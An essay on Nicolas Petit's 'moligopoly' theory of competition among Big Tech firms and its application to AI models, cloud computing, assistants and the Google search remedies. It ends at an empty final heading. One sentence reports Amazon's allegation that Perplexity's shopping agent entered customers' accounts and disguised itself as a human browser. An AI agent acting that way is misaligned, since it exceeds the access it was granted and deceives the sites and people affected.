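# Nicolas Petit on competition among Big Tech firms in AI and foundation models

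## What Petit means by moligopoly

Nicolas Petit is a professor of competition law (called antitrust law in the United States), which covers cartels, mergers and the conduct of powerful firms. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he has held the chair in competition law at the European University Institute in Florence since 2020 and served on the European Commission's High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence from 2018 to 2020. In his main work on the subject, *Big Tech and the Digital Economy: The Moligopoly Scenario* (2020), Petit asks whether the technology giants Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon, Microsoft and Netflix are monopolies.

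Petit argues that Big Tech firms, or at least some of them, hold a monopoly in a home market and compete with one another outside it. He calls this moligopoly, a blend of monopoly and oligopoly (a market with a few large sellers). He writes in Lit Hub's *On Big Tech's Moligopolists, the 21st Century's Robber Barons* that the usual picture of the firms as plain monopolists is "intuitively attractive but analytically wrong". He first set out the hypothesis four years earlier, in *Technology Giants, the Moligopoly Hypothesis and Holistic Competition* (2016), and his later, shorter remarks on generative AI start from it.

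### Monopoly power, network effects and tipping

Monopoly power is the lasting ability to raise price or lower quality without losing the market. In *Understanding Dynamic Competition* (2024), the Berkeley economist David Teece gives the US legal definition as the power to raise price profitably, or to exclude competitors, in a correctly defined market. The nearest idea in EU law is dominance, which means that a firm can act to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors and customers. Under either law, the analysis normally begins with the "relevant market", the set of products that buyers treat as close substitutes. Being a monopolist is lawful, and the law prohibits only the abuse of monopoly power, as Akman points out in *How do you solve a problem like Maria (or, say, Big Tech)?*, a review of Petit's book.

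In economics textbooks, a monopolist profits by restricting how much it sells. In a hypothetical example, a firm sells ten units at a price of 10 and would have to cut the price of every unit to 9 to sell an eleventh. Its revenue would fall from 100 to 99, so it stops at ten, and a buyer who would have paid 9 for a unit that costs 3 to make goes without one.

Digital services often don't work like this because of network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. In *Are “FANGs” Monopolies?* (2019), a working paper that led to the book, Petit expresses the most a user x will pay as p(x) = v(x)n(z). Here v(x) is the value of the service's own features to that user, and n(z) is the number of people the user expects to join, out of a population z. A messaging app with nobody else on it is worth nothing, however good its features. Each person who joins makes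 the app worth more to the others, so users will pay more as it grows. At some point further members add little, and the ordinary downward-sloping demand curve returns.

Petit uses this to show why small networks are more fragile than large ones. His example is a social network whose managers run more advertising than users will tolerate. If the network has three users (the numbers in his diagram are only illustrative), the first departures make it less useful to those who remain, so they leave too and the service collapses. If it has nine, the same kind of mistake loses it one user and the other eight stay.

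Tipping is the process by which network effects or scale give one firm most of a market. Until this happens, the market is untipped. Nobody can say in advance exactly how large a critical mass is needed for tipping. The empirical studies Petit cites typically put it between 10% and 25% of the potential market, and it changes as a firm's ambitions grow. Amazon needed a different critical mass as an online bookshop in 1997 than as a general online retailer in 1999. The firm that pays to bring a market to critical mass may not keep it. MySpace made the early investments in social networking, but Facebook, which was slower to make money from its users, took the market. A tipped market can also become untipped later, when technology or tastes change.

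### From the tipped market to the untipped one

Once a market has tipped, the winner collects monopoly rents, meaning profits it earns only because rivals cannot get in. Few firms compete with it directly, because a challenger would have to move a whole network of users more or less at once. In a passage that Akman quotes, Petit calls rivalry in a tipped market "very costly for the direct entrant" and also socially inefficient, because with network effects one large network can serve people better than several small ones.

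But the winner has little left to gain in its home market, because it already has most of the users it could have and each additional one is worth less. In Petit's account, the largest profits lie in markets that have not tipped yet. Those markets also pose the greatest danger, because a product from any of them may make the home market irrelevant, and nobody knows which market it will come from.

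An example with invented numbers, not Petit's, shows how strong the pull toward a new market can be. Suppose a firm holds 90% of a tipped market worth 100. It can gain at most another 10 there, while a 20% chance of winning a new market, also worth 100, is worth 20 before costs. Competing for the new market is the better choice unless the chance of winning drops below 10%, or competing there costs over 10 more than capturing the rest of the old market. Uncertainty about the next technology adds to the pull. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the new product, in a rival's hands, makes the old market worthless, a firm that stays out would lose 9 of its 90 on average. Competing for the new market would insure against some of that loss.

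Petit distinguishes direct entry, which means supplying a perfect substitute in an existing market, from indirect entry, which means supplying an imperfect substitute or a complement. The giants mostly use indirect entry against one another and direct entry against start-ups and firms outside the technology sector, as Nowag explains in another review, *Petit's Cat*. In *How to Evaluate Alleged Monopolies*, Cernak (2021) cites the book's own example of an indirect challenge, which involved Microsoft in the 1990s. Innovators built search engines, social networks and other internet applications instead of rival operating systems and office software.

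Petit (2018), in *American tech giants are fiercely competitive monopolies*, lists areas where the tech giants were then competing: cloud computing (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), self-driving cars (Google and Apple) and virtual reality (Microsoft and Facebook). When one of them gains a promising foothold, the others tend to copy it in case the technology takes off. Petit also counts bidding for engineers and for stakes in start-ups as competition, as well as rivalry between products owned by the same company, such as Google Maps and Waze. Rivalry of this last kind may improve both products, but it seems a weak example of competition because the same shareholders profit whichever one the user picks.

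Pierre Larouche, a competition lawyer who works on innovation, thinks the distinction between direct and indirect entry is too sharp. In *The Moligopoly Scenario as a research agenda*, he describes each of the giants as trying to push the others to the edge of the system in which people spend their time, while their home markets stay formally intact. Smartphone apps threatened to do this to Google's search engine by taking over most everyday traffic and leaving search with the unusual queries, and Google responded with Android. On this reading, indirect entry is a roundabout attack on the rival's monopoly.

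### The evidence from the firms' own filings

Petit assessed whether the companies face competition by reading the annual reports (10-Ks) that US-listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, along with financial analysts' company profiles, because he did not want to infer it from market shares. In a 10-K, managers describe the firm's competitors and the risks it faces. Cernak, an antitrust lawyer, reports that Petit found robust evidence in both sources that the companies face "intense, rapid, fierce, or formidable competition" from each other and from many other firms. Managers express fear of disruptive technology in many of the filings.

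These filings may exaggerate competition, since a company under antitrust investigation has an obvious reason to look embattled. Cernak, who once had a small part in drafting such disclosures, adds that they always include too much because lawyers want to ward off shareholder suits. Petit replies that senior executives must certify the filings' accuracy under severe penalties, and that studies have found companies also have incentives to play competition down. Others object that firms some twenty years old can hardly fear sudden collapse. Petit answers that they fear becoming irrelevant, as Yahoo and Nokia did, more than they fear bankruptcy.

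These replies seem good enough to answer doubts about the managers' sincerity. The harder problem is that a 10-K describes a company, while monopoly power exists in a market. Google's managers could truthfully report fierce competition in cloud computing and phones even if its position in search were as secure as ever. Nowag and Giorgio Monti, another competition law scholar, both make the general point. In *Recalibrating Competition Law*, Monti also wanted a control group. The manufacturer 3M admitted to monopoly power in an American court case, and if its filings read just like Google's, the language would tell us very little.

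Petit's other main evidence is financial. He reasons that if the giants were textbook monopolists, their revenue and profit from each extra unit should fall as they grow. The firms do not publish their output, so in the 2019 paper he divided reported revenue and costs by the number of customers, users or searches, and used the trend in these averages as a guide to what the latest unit brought in. Amazon's customer accounts grew from 1.5 million in 1997 to 304 million in 2015, while revenue per account rose from about $99 to $326 and revenue less the cost of sales rose from $19 to $91 per account. Facebook's revenue per daily user more than tripled between 2012 and 2017. Firms with figures like these want to grow and have no reason to restrict output.

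That is decent evidence against the picture of a monopolist who sells too little, but much weaker evidence of competition. Average revenue per user can rise because the service has improved, or because users have nowhere else to go and the firm shows them more ads, and the average alone can't distinguish the two. Petit himself lists fee increases and ad clutter among the practices that fit the monopoly model better.

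Another difficulty with the Google figures is that US searches fell from 52.6 billion in 2013 to 40.9 billion in 2016, while revenue per search rose from $0.51 to $1.04. Lower output with a higher return per unit is what textbooks predict of a monopolist, although the count may have missed many searches on phones.

Petit's argument is stronger on research spending. According to Petit, some of the Big Tech firms spend a larger share of revenue on research and development than is usual in defence or pharmaceuticals. They do not seem to have the "quiet life" that the economist John Hicks called the best of all monopoly profits in 1935.

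### What Petit and Teece added in 2021

The book explains why a giant would want to enter new markets, but it explains less about why some giants succeed there and others fade. Petit and Teece (2021) address that question in *Innovating big tech firms and competition policy*. They distinguish static competition, in which firms compete on price and output in an existing market, from dynamic competition, in which they compete through new technology and products. Digital firms have grown and diversified so much that they now compete with each other across markets, which Petit and Teece call broad-spectrum competition.

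Success in it depends on dynamic capabilities, roughly how well a firm's managers notice a change and rearrange data, people and other assets to meet it. Teece holds that this skill can often overcome network effects.

The next step is to sort profits by their source. Schumpeterian rents are the temporary reward for an innovation. Ricardian rents come from owning something scarce and superior, such as an exceptional engineering team. Monopoly rents come from keeping competitors out. Enforcers cannot tell from high profits alone which of these a firm is earning, and Petit and Teece want competition policy to consider consumers' long-term welfare, including innovation. In his 2024 paper, Teece describes the monopoly that enforcers should worry about as a firm that earns high profits, does not innovate and is sheltered from new entrants.

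This is a bolder position than the book's. In 2020 Petit accepted that the big tech firms had near-monopolies in their home markets. A year later he and Teece wrote that current market positions "do not reflect entrenched monopoly power", and that a few strategic errors could seriously damage a leader. The two views are compatible if "entrenched" means lasting, since a firm can have a real monopoly today that may not last. But then much depends on how long the monopoly lasts, and capabilities are hard to observe except through success. A firm that leads for twenty years may have excellent managers, or it may be in a market that rivals can't enter. Petit and Teece propose tests for whether competition is dynamic, which they call preliminary.

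Petit treats competition among the giants as enough to produce the right amount of invention, so he would give newcomers no special protection. Larouche also objects to this, arguing that established firms innovate differently because they have existing revenue to lose. His example is the race between Zoom and Microsoft Teams, in which Microsoft had to develop Teams to suit the rest of its product suite, while Zoom had no such suite to protect. If he is right, some products can go unmade despite vigorous rivalry among six incumbents, because none of them has an interest in making them.

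### Who protects the users of the core market?

The book was mostly well received. The economist Diane Coyle called it "a distinctive corrective against the current tendency toward groupthink on this subject", and a useful warning to think in detail about which harms Big Tech is causing. Renato Nazzini, a competition lawyer, wrote in *Beyond a bananas approach to antitrust* that Petit had given him the first theoretically sound account of what competition between "ecosystems" means, namely a monopoly in a core product joined to oligopoly in the markets around it.

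The most serious objection came from scholars whom Petit had invited to comment in an online symposium in the autumn of 2020. They argued that competition in other markets may not help customers in the markets a firm already dominates. Monti observes that the giants do not face competition in the markets they have caused to tip. A merchant who depends on Amazon's marketplace gets no lower fee because Amazon is fighting Microsoft for cloud customers. In the numerical example above, the firm goes after the 20 and keeps its 90, and it has no need to treat the customers behind the 90 any better. Andriychuk makes the objection in legal terms in *Moligopoly as the Coexistence of Structural Monopoly with Cognitive Oligopoly*, arguing that the giants may compete hard with each other and still abuse their dominance from time to time, and that enforcers intervene because of the abuse.

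On a page of his book that Nowag cites, Petit asks how competition in cloud computing could remove monopoly power in online commerce. He does not claim that it could. He argues that competition law should be stricter in tipped markets and more lenient in untipped ones, to limit firms' monopoly rents in their home markets and steer them towards competing elsewhere. A firm that cannot count on its rents has more reason to invent something new. In the slides for a September 2020 talk, *Big Tech & Digital Economy*, Petit gives priority to pressure on "naked monopoly rents", provided that enforcers preserve the efficiency that comes with a large market share.

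This is a substantive change from Petit's 2018 proposal, which would have ended the inquiry once a firm was found to be a moligopolist facing fierce rivalry on several fronts. The objection succeeds against that version, because the merchant on Amazon's marketplace would have had no recourse. The 2020 version does protect the merchant in principle, but it is open to question whether that protection would help much in practice.

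Monti doubts that it would. Petit rejects direct control of excessive prices, and Monti finds little in the remaining proposals that an enforcer could use against a dominant firm in a tipped market. Akman is more sympathetic to the theory but expects problems in practice. An authority that tries to reduce a monopolist's profits must first decide what the right price or output would be, which is more a regulator's job than a competition authority's.

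## The AI race as a contest for the next user interface

In March 2025, almost a year after the American launch, Meta brought its AI assistant to WhatsApp in Europe, where users open it through a new blue circle in the app (Davies and Iskander, *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?*, 2025). On 29 March, Petit called the feature interesting and recalled an argument from his book that winner-takes-most digital markets often come out of "a process of competition *for* the best User Interface".

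The emphasis on "for" is Petit's. Economists distinguish competition in a market, where several firms sell side by side, from competition for a market, where firms compete to win nearly all of it. On this view, Meta's blue circle is a bid for a market that has not yet tipped to one firm. Petit does not predict in the post that the market for AI assistants will tip, or take a position on whether Meta may use WhatsApp's existing users to win it.

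His other remarks from 2025 mostly concern related subjects. In May he discussed the balance of power between tech giants and the state in a conversation at the European University Institute. In August, when Elon Musk was threatening to sue Apple for favouring OpenAI in its App Store rankings, Petit teased him for being inconsistent about European digital rules. In September Politico quoted Petit on the investment by ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, in the French AI developer Mistral. A 2026 article on mergers he wrote with three co-authors covers AI in more detail, but focuses on chips. Most of what follows about assistants therefore applies Petit's general theory to facts he has not discussed at length.

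### What an assistant could displace

Someone who wants a flight or new shoes usually opens a search engine, an app or an online shop. If they ask an AI assistant first, the assistant chooses the website or seller. A search engine may still run in the background, but its owner can no longer show advertisements or see what the user does next. The assistant's owner could switch to another search engine without the user noticing.

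Each giant has a core market to defend. Google earns its money from people who begin with a search, and Apple controls which apps reach an iPhone. Amazon sells prominent placement in its shop, which is worth less when software does the shopping. According to the research centre ICLE, Amazon has sued the AI start-up Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's agent (an assistant that carries out tasks by itself) entered customers' accounts and disguised its activity as human browsing. Pinsent Masons' *Messaging platform faces EU antitrust scrutiny over AI restrictions* reports that Meta has changed WhatsApp's business terms to keep out rival assistants, which led to an EU investigation.

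Assistants may not tip the way social networks did. An assistant that drafts letters works just as well when nobody else has it, so the number of other users in Petit's formula hardly matters. Tipping would have to come from other sources, such as the extra feedback a firm with more users can learn from, or the difficulty of leaving an assistant that holds years of someone's files and preferences. Network effects could also arise indirectly if shops and software companies build connections only to the most popular assistants.

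### Why heavy spending proves little

Suppose the firm in the earlier example whose home market position was worth 90 faces a 30% risk of losing that position to a rival's assistant. Its expected loss is 27, so it would gain from spending up to 27 to remove the risk, even if its own assistant never made a profit.

The firm could use the money to improve its product or to shut rivals out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that spending 15 on a better assistant would reduce the risk from 30% to 10%. This would save 18 on average, for a net gain of 3. If spending 5 on restrictive contracts and default deals would reduce the risk by the same amount, the net gain would be 13. The firm does better by excluding its rivals, unless the extra business from a better assistant and the expected penalty for exclusion add up to more than 10. An outsider who sees only heavy spending cannot tell which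 course the firm has chosen.

*Big tech rivalry could be the key to competition in AI*, written in 2024 by Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform, takes heavy investment as a sign of fierce competition. It reports that the largest technology firms spent about 26% of their sales revenue on research and development in 2022, and supplied two thirds of the $27 billion that small AI firms raised in 2023. But this means that about $18 billion of the large firms' money went to possible challengers. Such funding can help a start-up compete in another giant's market, but it can also make the start-up cautious about competing with its investor.

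By November 2026, shareholders had become worried about the returns on AI investment, as Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*. They would worry less if they expected secure monopoly profits from AI. But defensive spending would also worry them, because it protects existing profits without adding new ones.

Excluding rivals is also often cheap. Rewriting WhatsApp's terms costs Meta almost nothing, while a data centre costs billions, so very high spending is mild evidence that a firm is at least trying to build something. Prices, rivals' access to users and switching between assistants are better evidence than total spending, and they differ across models, computing power and distribution.

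### Models: a changing lead

The evidence for competition is strongest among foundation models, the large models trained on broad data and used in products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. On 28 October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). Three weeks later it ranked Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). A market that had tipped to one firm would not change leaders this fast, and neither of November's top two firms is part of Big Tech.

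In *Competition between AI Foundation Models* (2023), Thibault Schrepel and Alex Pentland described strong, dynamic competition between models but warned that a handful of firms could still become entrenched. Later evidence on users also suggests competition, including a study of early generative AI by Asoni, Foschi, Latham and colleagues, *Contested Ground* (2025). Most of their survey respondents used several assistants, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?*, and about 1,600 firms were building applications. Using several services makes tipping less likely, because a newcomer can win some of a person's requests without persuading them to leave a rival. Asoni, Foschi and Latham disclose that they have advised technology firms on AI antitrust, including Microsoft on its partnership with OpenAI.

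In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra accept that competition was fierce when they wrote, but argue that large economies of scale and scope could later tip the market toward concentration. Training a model is a huge fixed cost, and one general model can serve lawyers, programmers and doctors, so the firm with the most users and uses can spread that cost most widely.

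How far this favours a single winner depends on what it costs to serve each user. Suppose that training costs $10 billion and that answering one user's questions takes $20 of computing a year. In the first year, a firm with 10 million users has a cost of $1,020 per user, a firm with a billion users $30, and a firm with two billion $25. The smallest firm could not survive, but the firm with a billion users could compete with the one twice its size. If serving each user cost almost nothing, as it does for many digital services, the largest firm's cost per user would be about half that of the firm with a billion users. The French competition authority found in its opinion on generative AI that this cost is not close to zero, because the computing power a service requires rises with the number of its users (Autorité de la concurrence, 2024).

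These figures suggest a market with a few large firms rather than one, as long as training costs stay at their current level. Martens, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, says training costs are growing exponentially (Martens, 2024). If training cost $100 billion, the cost per user would be $120 with one billion users and $70 with two billion, so the pressure towards a single firm would be much stronger.

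Data could also favour the incumbents. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* reports an estimate that 79% of major US news sites have blocked OpenAI's web crawlers, which leaves latecomers with less free text while Google, Microsoft and Meta keep their private data. This advantage is plausible, but there is little sign of it in the November 2026 rankings, where OpenAI and Anthropic, which began without a search engine or a social network, were ahead of all three.

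Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, further limit what the leaders can charge. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the strongest in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. The Rundown AI reports in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Many buyers would accept that trade for routine work, though probably not for the hardest tasks.

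Amazon's release also fits a prediction by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj, who suggest in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024) that the best hope for open AI may be a "rogue" technology giant that uses openness against its rivals. This is close to what one would expect from Petit's theory, since a giant has good reason to make a rival's product cheap when its own profits come from elsewhere. The openness may therefore end when it no longer serves the giant.

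### Computing power: the rivals' common supplier

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj are nevertheless pessimistic about competition overall. They start from an idea that Teece, Petit's later co-author, published in 1986. When an invention is easy to imitate, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the other things needed to bring it to market, which Teece called complementary assets. For AI these include data centres and established access to customers. Incumbents own many of these assets and can confine newcomers to a subordinate role.

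On this argument, concentration can last even if the lead among models changes rapidly. If competitors can match a new model within months, its developer has little time to profit from it, and more of the money goes to the firms that rent out the computers. CER put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about two thirds of the world cloud market in 2024. It added that they and the chipmaker Nvidia were perhaps the only businesses making money from foundation models. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* concludes that the cloud owners are best placed to win the AI race, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on them to train models and answer requests.

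The two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are therefore outside Big Tech but not independent of it. In 2024 Microsoft had a $13 billion deal for 49% of OpenAI, which had to use Microsoft's cloud exclusively. Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic. The Economist's *Cracks are appearing in OpenAI's dominant facade* reports that Microsoft and Nvidia, two of OpenAI's main backers, also invested in Anthropic on 18 November 2025.

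Petit's theory can accommodate these stakes, since he counts bidding for shares in start-ups as a form of competition between giants. But a firm that backs two rival laboratories depends less on which of them wins, and cloud contracts give it revenue from both. The same deals can help the laboratories, because a developer with several suppliers can bargain. The French institute Ifri (2025) finds that American giants dominate from models to distribution, but that competition among them forces them to offer better terms for access to their tools and infrastructure. This supports Petit's point that a buyer can benefit from rivalry among very large firms.

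Europe's position shows the limits of that benefit. Mistral reached a valuation of just under $12 billion in its 2025 fundraising, according to The Star's *Analysis-ASML-Mistral AI deal boosts Europe tech hopes as Trump rivalry heats up* (2025), and ASML's backing gave it an investor that does not sell cloud services. But Mistral still needs computing power, and much of the supply is American. The Dutch non-profit SOMO warned that public money for European AI companies could strengthen Microsoft and Amazon, as Armangau reported in *Brussels AI ambitions risk fuelling Big Tech dominance, watchdog warns* (2025).

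Open-weight developers face the same constraint. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published in The Business Times that month, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot would expect the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to those chips entirely. Open-weight developers are the best evidence of open competition between models, but they depend on chips whose supply is controlled by governments and a few companies.

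Petit's most specific statement about AI comes in a 2026 ProMarket article, written with Unekbas and colleagues, on Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm for $40 billion. Arm licenses chip designs to many firms, including Nvidia's competitors, and works closely with them to customize the designs. The European Commission feared that Arm would have less reason to supply those competitors if Nvidia owned it, and that they would hesitate to share their plans with Arm. Nvidia abandoned the purchase in 2022. Petit and his co-authors argue that Arm's independence preserved access to technology essential for new AI chips such as Google's tensor-processing units and Amazon's Trainium, which they call increasingly competitive with Nvidia's.

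That is a firmer commitment than anything in the WhatsApp post. Petit accepts that an authority can protect competition in AI by stepping in early, when a merger threatens an input that future rivals will need. Giants then challenge Nvidia from their own bases in search and retail, much as the moligopoly theory predicts. But Google announced its first tensor-processing unit in 2016, four years before Nvidia's bid for Arm, so Arm's independence can at most have helped later generations. Co-author Pierre Regibeau worked on the case as the Commission's chief competition economist.

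### Distribution: the likeliest place to tip

Competition authorities have paid much attention to the inputs used to build AI. France hosted a summit on them on 4 December 2026 (Autorité de la concurrence, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025) places the greatest risk of tipping, lock-in and foreclosure further down the chain, where models reach the public. It singles out mobile phones, because the owner of the operating system can build a model into it. Petit's remark about the user interface also applies most directly here.

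It is unclear from user numbers who is winning, because OpenAI has more users but Google's Gemini app grew by more than half in a year. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. The next month, Alphabet said that Gemini had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. The gap is wider than these figures suggest, since a monthly count includes people who don't use the app every week.

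Ramzanali and Thayer, writing in ProMarket, attribute Google's strength in AI to cash, computing power and data that it accumulated illegally through its search monopoly. They argue that its hold on search, advertising, phones and cloud computing still gives it an advantage over competitors. Gemini's growth is consistent with their account, but it is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that people came because the product got better. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in November 2025 after Google launched Gemini 3, he was reacting to the quality of the model. Comparing people who found Gemini already on their phones with people who had to look for it would be more useful than total user numbers, which cannot separate the two explanations.

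Other cases suggest that distribution helps a good product but does not guarantee success. CER notes that Microsoft used its control of Windows to push people towards its AI-powered search engine Bing, with little success by 2024. OpenAI gained its users without owning a phone operating system, a widely used browser or a social network. CER also sees a benefit in integration, since Google is unlikely to face a serious challenge in search unless the challenger can draw on the resources and users of a firm like Microsoft. A strict ban on tying an assistant to an existing product could therefore protect the incumbent that the assistant would challenge.

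It is unclear how much damage assistants have done to search so far. Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the judge in the US case against Google found that AI had made online search more competitive, though Google still dominated it. He thought AI might change search fundamentally someday, but "not anytime soon", according to Vasant's *US judge bets AI arms race will displace Google search monopoly* (2025).

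Petit drew a different lesson from that case in a paper he announced on 27 October 2025, arguing that it had found monopoly power "on the wrong side of the bargaining table". Google pays Apple to be the default search engine on iPhones, so he presumably means that much of the power belongs to Apple, which controls the device. His announcement is about search, but the reasoning also applies to AI. Whoever owns the interface where people start could charge model developers for access, and even an excellent model might then earn its developer very little.

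Google's payments to Apple also suggest how the race could end without a winner. In CER's account, the payments have probably weakened Apple's incentive to build its own search engine, and the two companies share the proceeds instead of competing for them. The giants could make similar arrangements for assistants, with one supplying the model and another the device. In Petit's theory, uncertainty keeps the giants competing. A long contract between two of them would remove some of that uncertainty and so reduce their reason to compete.

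## Whether competition law can deal with concentration in AI

In his 2020 book, Petit advises strict law in tipped markets and lenient law in untipped ones. This advice is hard to apply to AI because Big Tech firms often release new assistants through products that tipped long ago. When Meta adds a chatbot to WhatsApp, for example, an enforcer following Petit should be strict if the relevant market is messaging but lenient if it is assistants.

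### What Petit wants from the law

Marty, in *Protecting the competitive process not a competitive structure*, calls Petit's book anything but "a plaidoyer [plea] for big tech". Petit's later work on dynamic competition has met similar suspicion. Some readers see it as a modern version of the Chicago school, which persuaded American courts from the 1970s onwards that most conduct by large firms is efficient. Petit, Schrepel and Heiden (2026), in *Situating the Dynamic Competition Approach*, accept the comparison only in part. They describe their approach as innovation oriented, empirical, interdisciplinary and "enforcement friendly". They want to keep competition law and improve it, using tests that allow more accurate diagnosis and that courts can still administer.

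Critics doubt that the approach supports enforcement, because future innovation always seems to be a reason to wait. Petit and colleagues replied in their ProMarket article on mergers that regulators have used dynamic competition to intervene in several large cases, of which Nvidia's bid for Arm is the closest to AI. Another well-known example is the European Commission's 2017 decision on the chemical companies Dow and DuPont. The Commission feared that the merged company would drop competing research projects, so that some pesticides would never exist, a danger that an analysis confined to products already on sale would have missed. It made DuPont sell much of its pesticide business, along with most of that business's research organisation.

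Both examples are mergers, though, which an authority can block before anything has changed. The approach is harder to apply when a dominant firm is already shutting out rivals. Network Law Review's *Dominance in Motion* proposes looking at research spending, on the ground that market shares show "who won each race, not whether the race was run". That is a fair criticism of market shares, but every AI giant would pass a spending test, and Google spent heavily on research throughout the years when it was illegally protecting its search monopoly.

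Petit is much less favourable to regulation. Garicano, Holmström and Petit (2025), in *The Constitution of Innovation*, a manifesto for reviving European growth, criticise the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, for regulating the technology "before Europe has even created one major AI company". That is an exaggeration, given how highly investors valued Mistral in 2025. They also cite a study in which the EU's data protection law reduced venture investment in European technology firms by 26% relative to the United States, and argue that large companies can bear compliance costs that start-ups cannot. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero (2025), in *About ‘The Constitution of Innovation’*, calls the piece "largely anecdotal". His criticism applies more to the passage on the AI Act, which offers no data of its own, than to the one on data protection.

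The manifesto would keep competition law, which it lists among the few tasks the EU should concentrate on. Other rules would expire after a set period unless evidence showed a persistent market failure. In telecoms, one of its examples, governments set up special regulators to open the old monopolies and expected competition authorities to take over later, but decades later Europe still has both. The manifesto doesn't mention the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that sets fixed duties in advance for the largest platforms, but the same reasoning could apply to it.

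Petit generally argues that competition law is the right instrument but needs better tests, and that new regulation needs much stronger justification. On AI, he has taken only parts of this position, by criticising the AI Act and defending the intervention over Arm. Neither makes clear whether he thinks existing law is adequate for AI assistants or whether he thinks the DMA should cover them.

### Google's payments for default placement

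In August 2024 the American judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. For more than a decade Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make its search engine the default. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) describes the default positions as the most efficient channels for distributing a search engine. By securing them for itself, Google denied rivals the volume of queries they needed to improve.

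Petit says the case attributed monopoly power to the wrong side in the bargaining between Google and Apple. An invented example shows what he may mean. Suppose Google earns 100 a year from iPhone searches when it is the default and would earn 60 if Apple chose another engine, since many users would switch back. The default is then worth 40 to Google. If Microsoft would pay 10 for the same position, Google and Apple will settle on a price between 10 and 40. A price close to 40 would give Apple nearly all the value of the placement, which would suggest that Apple has more bargaining power.

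That may well be right about the iPhone, but it does not clear Google. Advertisers who want to reach people as they search still have to pay Google's prices, whoever gets the money in the end. Google can also outbid Microsoft partly because it has monopoly profits to lose. In a piece listed in ProMarket's *Google Antitrust Cases*, the economist Steven Salop argues that Google and Apple may even strengthen each other, with Google's payments contributing to Apple's own monopoly power in smartphones.

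A group of scholars supporting Google, which does not include Petit, denies that the payments excluded anyone. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Brief of Law & Economics Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026), their submission to the appeals court, points out that the contracts contained no exclusivity clause and that Apple was free to promote other engines. It adds that over 90% of American users would pick Google from a menu, so removing the defaults would change Google's share by less than one percentage point.

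But Google was also paying to stop Apple from making a rival the default, so a menu is the wrong comparison. In a field experiment reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) found that policies that expose people to another engine reduce Google's share more than policies that merely make them choose. Many people seem to learn that a different engine is acceptable only by using it.

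The US government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. During the remedy trial in April 2025, Petit wrote that the law offers better options than a breakup if the aim is to punish or compensate. He also called the case an example of "time inconsistency", in which a correction that looks efficient today causes economic distortions later. The usual worry is that firms will invest less in winning a market if they expect the authorities to take it away afterwards.

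In September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale. He banned exclusive distribution contracts and told Google to share some of its search data with competitors, but let it keep paying for default placement. Kimmelman objects that these payments were the central offence. Mehta reasoned that banning the payments would give Google a windfall, hurt the companies that depend on them and disrupt consumers. The first reason is strong, since Google would keep most of its users and save billions. The data sharing may achieve little. Allcott and his co-authors estimate that giving Google's data to Microsoft would have a limited effect on market shares.

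Generative AI gave Mehta a reason for restraint in his ruling, because well-funded AI companies looked better able to challenge Google than ordinary search engines had been. It also led him to extend the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini app, which did not exist when the government filed the case in 2020, so that Google could not repeat with assistants what it had done in search.

The ban on exclusivity may not cover the most important arrangement. In January 2026 Apple agreed to build its AI features on Google's Gemini models. Bloomberg Law's *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech’s Antitrust Catch-22* compares this with the search contract, which it describes as "a kind of non-aggression pact between giants". Even with the ban, Apple can rent a good model instead of developing one.

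Both sides have appealed. Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states warn that Google will otherwise be free to buy "tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026.

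### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

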